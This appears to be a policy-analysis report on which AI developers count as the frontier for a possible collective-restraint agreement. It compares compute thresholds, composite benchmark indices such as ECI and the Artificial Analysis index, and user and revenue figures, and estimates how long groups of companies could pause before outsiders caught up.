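The forecast's assumption that final training runs take 40% of a company's compute now looks too high. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly in 2025 between research and development and serving its users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises evidence from the stock market listings of MiniMax and Z.ai that final training runs take a minority of research and development compute. If OpenAI is similar, final runs took less than a quarter of its compute. This alone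 would reduce the forecast number of large models. However, the database misses some models, and Kumar and Manning expect this to make their medians too low.

### From models to developers

Epoch's 33 models came from only twelve developers. OpenAI had eight, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, Mistral, xAI, Zhipu and the American start-up Inflection had two each, and ByteDance, Nvidia, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco had one each. Ten of the twelve developers are among the twenty candidates. Inflection and Aramco are missing, which shows that a list based on products and headlines can miss a company that an input-based definition includes.

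The twelve developers therefore had 2.75 models each on average. If that ratio held, the 165 models forecast for 2028 would come from sixty developers. But the forecast is cumulative, so a company that trains a new model every six months raises the total even if no new company enters. The same twelve developers could reach 165 with about fourteen models each. The number of models can grow while the number of firms stays the same, so the forecast does not show that restraint becomes impossible.

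Kumar and Manning's method has one link to the number of developers, which is the largest model's share of all the compute used to train that year's released models. A share of 50% means that at most two developers could have trained a model that size, and a share of 5% means at most twenty. OpenAI's GPT-3 had a 46% share in 2020, and the largest model of 2024 had about 10%, so the maximum rose from two to about ten in four years. Kumar and Manning expected more companies to join the developers at the top.

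Estimates of companies' whole computing fleets suggest a more concentrated field. Epoch measures fleets in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Its median estimates for December 2025 were:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19% |
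| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10% |

Squaring and summing these shares gives an HHI of about 2,220, or an effective number of 4.5 firms. The five are therefore close to equal in size, which helps restraint because no member is so small that it has little to lose from ending cooperation. The figures are rough because Google DeepMind's fleet could be between 1 million and 2.5 million, and the totals include chips used to serve users.

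Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) acknowledges that leading Chinese developers belong in such a comparison, but Epoch started with American companies because it knew more about them. Epoch has also estimated that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. All Chinese companies and institutions together would therefore have the equivalent of about 2 million H100s, only slightly more than OpenAI has. The gap between the two countries' developers looks very large on compute alone.

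### Where the measure breaks

OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how a compute limit can fail to stop progress. Each new generation of GPT models had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the last. To continue the pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. During post-training, which follows pretraining, a model learns to follow instructions or reason through problems.

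If developers had agreed in early 2025 never to exceed the compute used to train GPT-4.5, OpenAI could have built GPT-5 without breaking the agreement. Epoch expected this drop in training compute to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more, but one generation may be enough to defeat the purpose of a restraint agreement.

When EU officials drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute, so more compute usually meant a larger model trained on more data. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, describes how this changed. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, which was probably its base model. The extra training for o1 probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Using the same amount of compute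 for more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

Adding up every operation therefore treats very different kinds of training as equal. This may become less of a problem as developers use more compute for reasoning training, which also counts towards the total. That compute was growing tenfold every three to five months when Epoch wrote, and a developer that continued at that pace would soon exceed any fixed threshold. Until then, the developer could gain a lot of capability while staying below the threshold.

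Developers also learn to pretrain more efficiently. Epoch compared the compute used to train several models with the amount their benchmark scores implied. DeepSeek-V2 was trained with 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP but scored like a model trained with 4.6 times as much. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the European threshold, but scored like a model above it. Some of the difference is error in the method, which can be off by a factor of two or more. Still, models below a fixed threshold gradually become more capable.

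No single compute threshold can account for both efficiency gains and the growing number of models. Regulators could respond to efficiency gains by lowering the threshold every year or so, but the growing number of models gives them a reason to raise it, because each year more companies that are nowhere near the frontier exceed it.

Distillation gives outsiders a more direct way around a compute limit. A smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" and can perform nearly as well with much less training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Most rules count only the student's training, even though the teacher's compute made the result possible. Meta used its very large Llama 4 Behemoth to train smaller Llama 4 models. An outsider could train a student on answers collected from a member's chatbot, and so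 benefit from the member's compute without paying for it or having to report it.

What belongs in the total is also disputed. Developers increasingly train on synthetic data, meaning text that other models have written. Microsoft used about a quarter of the pretraining budget for its phi-4 model to produce such text with GPT-4o. The EU counts this compute, but Biden's order did not, and Epoch leaves it out of its estimates. A model that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and another 2 × 10²⁴ to produce its data would be above a 10²⁵ threshold by the EU's method, at 1.1 × 10²⁵, but below it by Epoch's, at 9 × 10²⁴. Current rules don't count the compute used for reward models, which grade a model's answers during training. Parties to an agreement would have to settle such questions before they could tell who had broken it.

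Epoch counts DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 by fine-tuning V3. Grouping a model with its fine-tuned versions makes little difference to a count of developers if the same company made them all. It matters when another company does the fine-tuning, because that company may have used very little compute to produce a highly capable model.

Capability can also increase after training. Anthropic's Claude Code gives an existing model access to files, tools and databases, which makes it much better at programming. Letting a model work on a question for longer has a similar effect. If an agreement restricted only training, its members could therefore keep improving their products during a pause. That would make the pause easier for them to accept, but less effective if its purpose was to delay a dangerous capability.

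Even an agreed count has to be verified. An inspector could look for very large data centres, but developers can divide a training run between several sites. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argues that this challenges compute thresholds. The total number of operations would be the same, but the inspector would have to identify the activity at each site that belonged to the run and add it up. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so cloud companies could help. Those companies would know how many chips a customer had used, though not necessarily what for.

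### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds use them to find models worth examining, without claiming that the number of operations measures danger exactly. Kumar and Manning, citing earlier work by Heim and Koessler, describe a threshold as a first filter, after which a regulator can test the models and drop the harmless ones. Epoch's article with Google DeepMind reaches a similar conclusion after listing the flaws of thresholds. Companies allocate compute before training, auditors can check it afterwards, and the same unit works for every developer. The most capable models will also probably keep coming from the companies that spend the most.

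This is a good defence of a rule that aims to find the leaders. Lawmakers can tolerate a few mistakes, because the EU can change its threshold and regulators can use other evidence about models below it. Members of a voluntary agreement have less room for error, because they have no authority over a capable outsider that their threshold misses, and they may learn of the mistake only when the outsider releases a model.

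The compute filter is more useful for deciding what members promise than for deciding who needs to be a member. A developer can count its own operations precisely, but membership decisions rely on outsiders' estimates, which are least accurate for the companies that matter most. Epoch rated none of its 19 estimates for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models as high-precision.

### Which developers qualify

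Most of the evidence for the twenty developers comes from Epoch's list, which stops in mid-2025. In the table, "yes" means a published estimate is above the line, and "probably" means that the estimate is uncertain or that the developer has likely crossed the line since.

| Developer | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Yes | Yes | Grok-3, 4.6 × 10²⁶; Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶ |
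| Anthropic | Yes | Probably | Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶, speculative |
| OpenAI | Yes | Probably | GPT-4.5, with estimates on both sides of 10²⁶; largest fleet |
| Google | Yes | Probably | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10²⁵; newer models and second-largest fleet |
| Meta | Yes | Possibly | Llama 3.1-405B, 3.8 × 10²⁵; large fleet |
| ByteDance | Yes | Unknown | Doubao-pro, 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Zhipu | Yes | Unknown | GLM-4-Plus, 3.6 × 10²⁵; GLM-4, 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
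| Nvidia | Yes | Unknown | Nemotron-4 340B, 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Mistral | Probably | Unknown | Mistral Large 2, 2.1 × 10²⁵, low-precision |
| Huawei | Probably | Unknown | Pangu Ultra, 1.1 × 10²⁵, barely above the line |
| Alibaba | Probably | Unknown | Qwen-2.5 72B, 7.9 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek | Probably | Unknown | R1-0528, about 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Moonshot AI | Probably | Unknown | Kimi K2, about 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Microsoft | Unknown | Unknown | No listed model, despite a thorough search in 2025 |
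| Amazon | Unknown | Unknown | No listed model, but a large owner of AI chips |
| Cohere, MiniMax, Tencent, Baidu and Xiaomi | Unknown | Unknown | No listed model |

Ten developers meet a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP on the 2025 estimates. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were below it at the time but would need little growth to cross it. A developer at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cross it in nine months if its training compute grew fivefold a year, the rate at the frontier. Thirteen developers is a reasonable estimate for late 2026, but it is uncertain because Chinese developers' compute may have grown more slowly.

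SpaceXAI is the only developer with a high-precision estimate at the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. The other estimates are doubtful. For GPT-4.5, Epoch estimates 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the forum discussion gives 100 to 200 times the compute of DeepSeek's model, or 3 to 6 × 10²⁶. Developers have enough chips that four or five qualifying is more plausible than only one. Epoch says a developer with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once, and five such runs would take about 10²⁶ FLOP in total. But having the chips does not prove that a company used them for a single model. Some developers whose training compute is unknown could probably reach the threshold too, including Microsoft, Amazon and any Chinese developer with a tenth of the country's compute.

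A threshold of 10²⁶ gives a group of four or five developers, which is small enough to manage collective restraint. In the basic repeated game, up to eleven equal firms can sustain restraint if the annual interest rate is 10% and responding to cheating takes a year. At a threshold of 10²⁵, restraint would therefore just hold among the ten documented developers, but not among the probable thirteen.

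The smaller group probably leaves out companies that could catch up with it. Kimi K2 was trained with about 170 times less compute than Grok 4, a gap of more than three years at the frontier's usual growth rate. But Epoch found that Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by only seven months on average since 2023. If members slowed to half speed, a seven-month lead would last fourteen months, whereas members judging by compute would expect more than six years. A pact among the developers above 10²⁶ FLOP might be small enough to hold together, but DeepSeek or Moonshot could overtake its members within about a year.

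## Defining the frontier by benchmark capability

A capability definition ranks developers by how well their models perform, regardless of the resources used to train them, so it can include companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that a compute threshold may miss. A single benchmark is too narrow to measure overall performance, so analysts combine several into a composite score. Epoch AI publishes one composite, and Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes another. The two composites place rather different sets of developers near the frontier.

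### Building a composite score

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) borrows its method from educational testing. Examiners sometimes need to compare students who sat different exams, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies the same statistics to models that took different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the underlying approach, which puts models and benchmarks on one numerical scale. Scores follow an S-shaped curve:

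expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is the slope, or how steeply scores rise with capability. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model at 150 would score 50%, one at 160 would score 73%, one at 180 would score 95%, and one at 190 would score 98%. Ten more points of capability add 23 percentage points to the score in the middle of the curve but only 3 near the top.

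ECI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. The calculation gives more weight to benchmarks that best separate models, so nobody chooses the weights by hand. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores a model only if it has results on at least four benchmarks. The results come from Epoch's own tests, independent leaderboards, and developers, who may report only their favorable results.

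Artificial Analysis chooses the weights in its Intelligence Index by hand. Version 5, launched on 27 October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), averages nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge.

| Evaluation | What the model has to do | Weight | Leading developer at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Complete tasks from long business projects | 15% | Anthropic |
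| AutomationBench-AA | Run workflows across simulated business apps | 5% | Google |
| GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% | Meta |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Write code changes that a project's maintainer would accept | 15% | Anthropic |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks in a computer terminal | 10% | Moonshot AI |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific research tasks in a terminal | 15% | OpenAI |
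| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% | OpenAI |
| AA-Omniscience | Recall facts without making them up | 15% | Anthropic |
| HLE-Diamond | Answer difficult expert questions | 10% | Anthropic |

Most of these produce a percentage, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which rises when judges prefer a model's work to a rival's. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so the 1,812 that Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored at launch becomes 0.656. At a weight of 15%, that adds 9.8 points to the total. The judges are models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Artificial Analysis uses three of them to reduce bias, but a company that an agreement included or excluded on this basis could reasonably object that its rivals' models had judged its work.

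Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of model designs, shows how the categories combine. Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. These scores average 26.05, and the model's official total is 26.0. Raschka warns that the average and the total can differ, because Artificial Analysis freezes the Elo rating in the total while the published rating keeps changing.

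### Turning points into months

Dividing a score gap by the annual rise in the leading score gives the time lag. If the leading score rises 15 points a year, a developer five points behind is four months behind. Epoch AI put the pace at 14 points a year in its early September 2026 edition, so the same gap would be 4.3 months. A lead of this size is worth having because, when Epoch launched ECI, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, as measured by the research organisation METR.

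Companies release models in jumps, so an earlier leader rarely has exactly the follower's score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, lists three ways to estimate the lag despite this: use the nearest earlier leader above the follower, use the nearest one below it, or compare smooth trend lines. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scores 157.33 on ECI. The nearest earlier leader above it is OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which scores 158.55 and was released 4.4 months before. The nearest below it is GPT-5.3 Codex, which scores 156.22 and was released 5.3 months before. Claude Fable 5 led at the time with 162.48, and dividing its 5.15-point lead over Kimi K3 by the trend of 14 points a year gives a lag of 4.4 months.

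These results are close, but the methods can differ by more. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, with an average gap of 8 points. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would correspond to a lag of almost seven months. This can happen when the leaders have just made a large jump, because they are then many points ahead of a level they passed only recently.

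### Counting on the Epoch index

The table lists each developer's best score, from Epoch's early September edition, among models released by 2 August 2026. The last column converts the gap into time at a rate of 14 points a year.

| Developer | Best model | ECI | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 0.77 | 0.7 |
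| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 157.33 | 5.15 | 4.4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.42 | 6.06 | 5.2 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.61 | 7.87 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash 0731 | 154.35 | 8.13 | 7.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.33 | 8.15 | 7.0 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.5 | 153.90 | 8.58 | 7.4 |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.2 | 152.02 | 10.46 | 9.0 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | 147.76 | 14.72 | 12.6 |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 143.11 | 19.37 | 16.6 |
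| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.51 | 19.97 | 17.1 |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | 131.04 | 31.44 | 26.9 |
| Amazon | Amazon Nova Pro | 123.85 | 38.63 | 33.1 |
| Cohere, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Xiaomi and Huawei | No scored model by that date | – | – | – |

Two developers are within three months of the leader, four are within six months, and nine are within twelve. The scores for Microsoft and Amazon date from December 2024, so both may be closer to the leader than they appear. A developer may lack a score only because too few people have tested its models, so a missing score doesn't show that the developer is weak.

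Comparing developers with past leaders instead of using the trend gives almost the same result. A developer is within twelve months if its best model beats the leader of a year earlier, OpenAI's o3-pro at 147.51. MiniMax narrowly qualifies, bringing the twelve-month group to ten developers, while the three-month and six-month groups stay the same. MiniMax would also qualify under the trend method if the assumed rate were 15 points a year instead of 14.

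The size of the group is very sensitive to the six-month cut-off. Google, DeepSeek, Meta and SpaceXAI are all between 6.7 and 7.4 months behind, so a cut-off of seven and a half months would double the group from four to eight. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% intervals are 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5 and 154.7 to 159.7 for Kimi K3. At the ends of those ranges, Moonshot could be level with Anthropic or more than nine months behind it.

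Thinking Machines, an American start-up outside the twenty, also qualifies, as Inflection and Aramco did on compute. Its model Inkling-Small scores 150.17 and is 10.6 months behind the leader.

### Counting on the Artificial Analysis index

Version 5 of the Intelligence Index was only about a week old in early November 2026 and had no measured rate of progress, so converting its points into months takes some guesswork. GPT-6 Astra, which was available by 4 September, scores 57 on version 5. By early November the leading score was 59, a pace of about 12 points a year. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead with 65 in mid-November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Largely because of that one release, the pace since September rises to about 40 points a year.

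The next table applies both speeds to the version 5 scores from early November. Most of the scores come from Artificial Analysis's launch results and Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

| Developer | Model | Version 5 score | Months behind at 12 points a year | Months behind at 40 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 1 | 0.3 |
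| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Meta | Muse Wonder Full | 50 | 9 | 2.7 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 13 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash 1017 | 32 | 27 | 8.1 |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.3 | 32 | 27 | 8.1 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 4 | 26 | 33 | 9.9 |

At the slower speed, three developers are within three months, the same three are within six months, and four are within twelve. At the faster speed, the counts are four, five and eight. These are minimums, because the table covers only eight of the twenty developers. SpaceXAI and Alibaba would probably join the twelve-month group. Tom's Hardware reports that SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 beats Gemini 4 Carbon on knowledge work, and Alibaba was close behind Moonshot on ECI.

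Google moves the most, from fifth on Epoch's index to first on this one. Meta also rises, while Moonshot falls from third to fifth. DeepSeek was level with Meta on ECI in August but is 18 points behind it here. Companies released new models in the three months between the tables, so the difference in tests explains only part of these changes.

A ranking closer in time to Epoch's helps to separate the two causes. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Zhipu and Google. A month earlier, ECI had put Google ahead of Zhipu by 2.6 points and Moonshot ahead of Meta by 3. So some of the movement comes from the choice of tests, but Google climbed from seventh to first in two months mostly because of a new model.

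The order of developers also changes when users judge the models instead of tests. The website Arena shows people two anonymous answers and lets them vote for the better one. In its overall ranking for late November, reproduced in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) by the Chinese technology site IT之家, a Google model came first with 1,527 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, came 22nd with 1,488. On the usual Elo formula, a 39-point gap means voters would prefer Google's model about 56% of the time. Voters also put Claude Opus 4.6, from February, one point above Claude Fable 5.2. These votes measure what people enjoy using and are a poor guide to which developer could reproduce a dangerous skill.

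### Tests wear out and settings matter

A benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, which researchers call saturation. The physics test in version 5 originally had 70 questions, but seven frontier models solved 30 of them on all five attempts, so Artificial Analysis scores only the other 40. A definition of the frontier as "above 80% on this benchmark" would soon cover companies well behind the leaders, just as a fixed compute threshold does.

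Replacing saturated tests keeps the top models distinguishable, but the new scores can't be compared with earlier ones. When Artificial Analysis moved its index from version 4.3 to version 5, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was just ahead of GPT-6 Astra in the early-September edition, but Astra leads by 57 to 49 on version 5. Neither change shows progress or decline by the companies. Artificial Analysis has also launched a separate Progress Index to track capability over time on one continuous scale.

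ECI avoids a sudden break by recalculating every model's score together. The drawback is that an old model's score can shift when new results arrive, even if nobody has retested that model, so a company near a cut-off could join or leave the frontier without doing anything.

New editions also take time to cover existing models. By 2 November, only 15 of the 110 models in Raschka's gallery had version 5 totals. An agreement that relied on the latest edition would have had to wait, or use the old edition for companies not yet covered by the new one.

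Some developers prepare their models for particular benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively, which would make the measured gap between open-weight and closed models too small. Artificial Analysis has responded by using more tests with private questions or answers, which developers cannot train on. These tests made up 40% of its index before version 4.3 and make up 60% in version 5. The open-weight gap is wider in version 5, which fits Epoch's suspicion, although harder tests could also widen it.

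How a tester runs a model can affect its score as much as which model is tested. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its maximum effort setting, where it spends longest on each task, but 35 at its lowest. The lower score is 11 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro's and 3 above that of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Maximum effort costs $10.04 per task, compared with $0.98 at low effort. The software used to run the model also affects the score, because it controls which tools the model can use and how many steps it may take. Artificial Analysis runs its coding test three times in its own program, Stirrup. The same model might score higher in its developer's own software.

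The best setting is the natural choice for a list of companies that want to be recognised as leaders. For an agreement, it may be worth testing outsiders at settings more generous than any customer would pay for, because members need to know what an outsider could do if it tried. A company that wants to stay out of the agreement has an incentive to look less capable, and could publish only a cheap version of its model.

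### Leaders change and hide models

The model with the top ECI score changes often, but the leaders come from few companies. GPT-4 held the top score for almost a year, from March 2023 to February 2024. As of August 2026, no later model had held it for four months. From September 2024 to June 2026, thirteen reasoning models set new records, ten of them from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic.

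Under a relative cut-off, each new record raises the score that every other company needs. If Meta's version 5 score stayed at 50, Claude Fable 5.2 would have widened Meta's gap to the leader from 9 points to 15 within a couple of weeks. A copy of Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* from 16 November lists Fable 5.2 first and Gemini 4 Carbon behind it. Days later, Artificial Analysis announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken second place. A membership rule could average the gap over several months so that it doesn't expel a company every time a rival releases a model.

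Indices also miss models that companies have trained but not released. A developer may have a much better model than the one it sells, so gaps between public models can understate or overstate the gaps between developers. This problem gets worse under collective restraint. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to stop releasing models but continued training, Moonshot would appear to catch up on ECI after 4.4 months, even if both companies had kept their full lead in private. ECI would show the same result if they stopped training as well, but in that case Moonshot would actually have caught up.

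Members could give an auditor access to unreleased models, but outsiders have no reason to do so. Outsiders' releases therefore remain the main evidence of how close they are to the frontier. Capability scores reveal their progress late, because an outsider has already built a model by the time anyone else can test it. Benchmarks are therefore more useful for choosing members than for defining what members promise.

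### One dangerous capability

A general score averages many skills, but an agreement might concern only one. On Terminal-Bench-Science, GPT-6 Astra scores 63%, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 59%, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 34%. Most open-weight models that Artificial Analysis tested score under 10%. Moonshot has nearly four fifths of the leader's score on the launch version of the whole index, but just over half on this test. An agreement about scientific research could therefore start with a shorter list than one about AI in general.

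The same may be true of cyberattacks. In November, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers after the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, PYMNTS reports. Google is offering Gemini 4 Carbon to cyber defenders first, which Tom's Hardware compares to how Anthropic handled its Mythos model. If the cyber frontier is defined as the developers that have restricted their own models, it contains three companies, compared with nine within a year of the leader on ECI.

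That is weak evidence of who has the capability, because a company willing to release such a model to everyone would not appear on the list, and that is the outsider the three would need to worry about. Independent tests are better, and Epoch publishes a separate cyber index for this reason. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model can have a cyber score without having enough results for a general one. A specialised hacking model might also score poorly on the general index, so a general cut-off could miss it.

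Choosing a single skill may also add a company to the frontier instead of removing one. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67% when version 5 launched. Terminal work is a large part of both programming and hacking, so members worried about cyberattacks would have good reason to test Kimi before deciding they could do without Moonshot.

### The count in early 2025

Early in 2025, Amodei put the frontier at three to five American companies and one Chinese company. Epoch's September 2026 edition also covers models from that time, and its scores are consistent with his count. At the end of February 2025, OpenAI led with o1 at 142.67. Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek were within six months of OpenAI, converting score gaps to time at 14 points a year. xAI was too, if Grok 3 is counted from its February announcement, a date that Epoch AI records, rather than from its April release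 to developers. Including xAI, that makes four American companies and one Chinese company.

Nine of the twenty developers were within twelve months at that time, the same number as in August 2026. Moonshot and Zhipu have since replaced Microsoft and Mistral, which raised the number of Chinese companies in the group from two to four. DeepSeek was the only Chinese developer within six months in early 2025, but Moonshot and Alibaba had overtaken it by August 2026. Epoch's estimate of the Chinese lag since 2023 averages seven months and ranges from four to fourteen, with Kimi K3 near the low end.

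### How long each group could stop

The ECI gaps show how long members could completely stop advancing before an outsider caught up, assuming outsiders keep improving at the frontier's usual speed.

| Members | Number | Next outsider | Longest full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 2 | Moonshot AI | 4.4 months |
| The same, with Moonshot and Alibaba | 4 | Google | 6.7 months |
| The same, with Google, DeepSeek, Meta and SpaceXAI | 8 | Zhipu | 9.0 months |
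| The same, with Zhipu | 9 | Thinking Machines | 10.6 months |
| The same, with Thinking Machines | 10 | MiniMax | 12.6 months |

Both developers within three months are American. Of the four within six months, two are American and two are Chinese. Of the nine within twelve months, five are American and four are Chinese.

On these numbers, collective restraint for a few months looks feasible because two companies would be enough. A twelve-month stop would need ten, just under the repeated game's limit of eleven at 10% interest. In Selten's model, however, a group of ten has almost no chance of forming an effective cartel. The ten companies here also answer to two rival governments.

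Choosing the four-company group as a compromise would have been a mistake in August because it left out Google, which led the other index three months later.

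## Defining the frontier by users and revenue

Harm from ordinary use of AI grows with a developer's reach, meaning its users or revenue. If an assistant gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in a million, a company with a billion conversations a day causes about a thousand cases daily, while one with a million conversations a day causes one. Reach also indicates commercial power, because a company with many committed customers can worsen its terms without losing all of them.

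Users and revenue are a poor guide to who can build the most dangerous model. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon topped the Artificial Analysis index while only a small group of cybersecurity specialists could use it, according to Infobae's *Gemini superó los 1.000 millones de usuarios* (2026). A definition based on each model's users would have left out this model, while one based on each company's total users would have included Google, but because of its other models.

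### Counting users

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in October 2026 that the Gemini app had reached one billion users. Associated Press' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026) doesn't specify the period over which those users were counted, but Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) treats the figure as monthly. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to X and xAI (2025), Musk companies that sued OpenAI and Apple that month.

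These numbers do not show that Gemini is bigger, because they are more than a year apart and a weekly count is stricter than a monthly one. Suppose 100 million people open an app every day and another 100 million open it once a month. The app would have 200 million monthly users but only about 125 million in a typical week.

| Service | Figure | Period | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | 1 billion worldwide | Monthly | October 2026 | Company statement |
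| ChatGPT | About 700 million worldwide | Weekly | August 2025 | Court complaint |
| ChatGPT search | 159.1 million in the EU | Monthly average | October 2025 to March 2026 | Company report required by law |
| Claude | 2% of ChatGPT's traffic | Not stated | May 2025 | Outside estimate |

The estimate for Anthropic's Claude comes from the web analytics company Similarweb, as reported in Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează*. It measures traffic, so converting it to a number of people requires knowing how often each person visits.

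Ranking Meta AI, Grok, Copilot, Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek alongside these services would require monthly user counts that share one definition. That is hard because some assistants are built into other products. Meta AI is in WhatsApp and Instagram, and Copilot is in Windows. Someone who taps the assistant once while searching for a message may count the same as someone who works with ChatGPT all day.

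### How concentrated chatbot use is

User counts do not produce proper market shares, because one person can use three chatbots and be counted in all three totals. Shares of visits or spending do add up to 100%. X and xAI's complaint gives ChatGPT's share on several such measures. It does not give each rival's share, but ChatGPT's share alone is enough to put limits on the HHI.

ChatGPT had around 80% of chatbot use on the web in the United States. The HHI would be 80² + 20² = 6,800 if a single rival had the other 20%, and close to 6,400 if many tiny rivals shared it. Because ChatGPT's share is so large, the missing breakdown of its rivals' shares makes little difference to the HHI.

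| Measure in the complaint | ChatGPT's share | HHI | Effective number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web use, United States | About 80% | 6,400–6,800 | 1.5–1.6 |
| US share in 2024, from an OpenAI executive's testimony | 85% | 7,225–7,450 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Web use on mobile phones | Close to 90% | 8,100–8,200 | 1.2 |
| Worldwide spending in mobile apps | About 97% | About 9,370 | 1.1 |

The last share follows from X and xAI's claim that people had spent 30 times as much in the ChatGPT app as in all rival apps combined. The concentration index in every row is far above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

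The industry looks quite different when measured by number of users. Rijo's figures imply that Gemini had about 650 million monthly users in October 2025, not far from ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users two months earlier. Two companies of roughly equal size would give an effective number of 2. Both descriptions could be accurate if most Gemini users opened it only occasionally, or mainly used the phone app, which web trackers do not count.

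The complaint's figures are allegations by a competitor with a reason to make OpenAI look dominant. They also predate Gemini's latest growth and omit businesses that connect their own software to a model through an application programming interface (API), an omission that matters most for Anthropic.

### Revenue and business customers

Anthropic filed a prospectus for its first public share sale on 26 October 2026. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. In the first half of 2026 it was $16.29 billion.

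Mediafax reported that OpenAI's revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024 and that in mid-2025 the company expected more than $12 billion for the full year. Comparing these figures with the traffic estimate shows how much Anthropic's position depends on whether the market is measured by revenue or traffic.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic's share of the two | Effective number for the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
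| Chatbot traffic, May 2025 | 100 | 2 | 2% | 1.04 |
| Revenue, 2024 | $3.7 billion | $0.39 billion | 9% | 1.2 |
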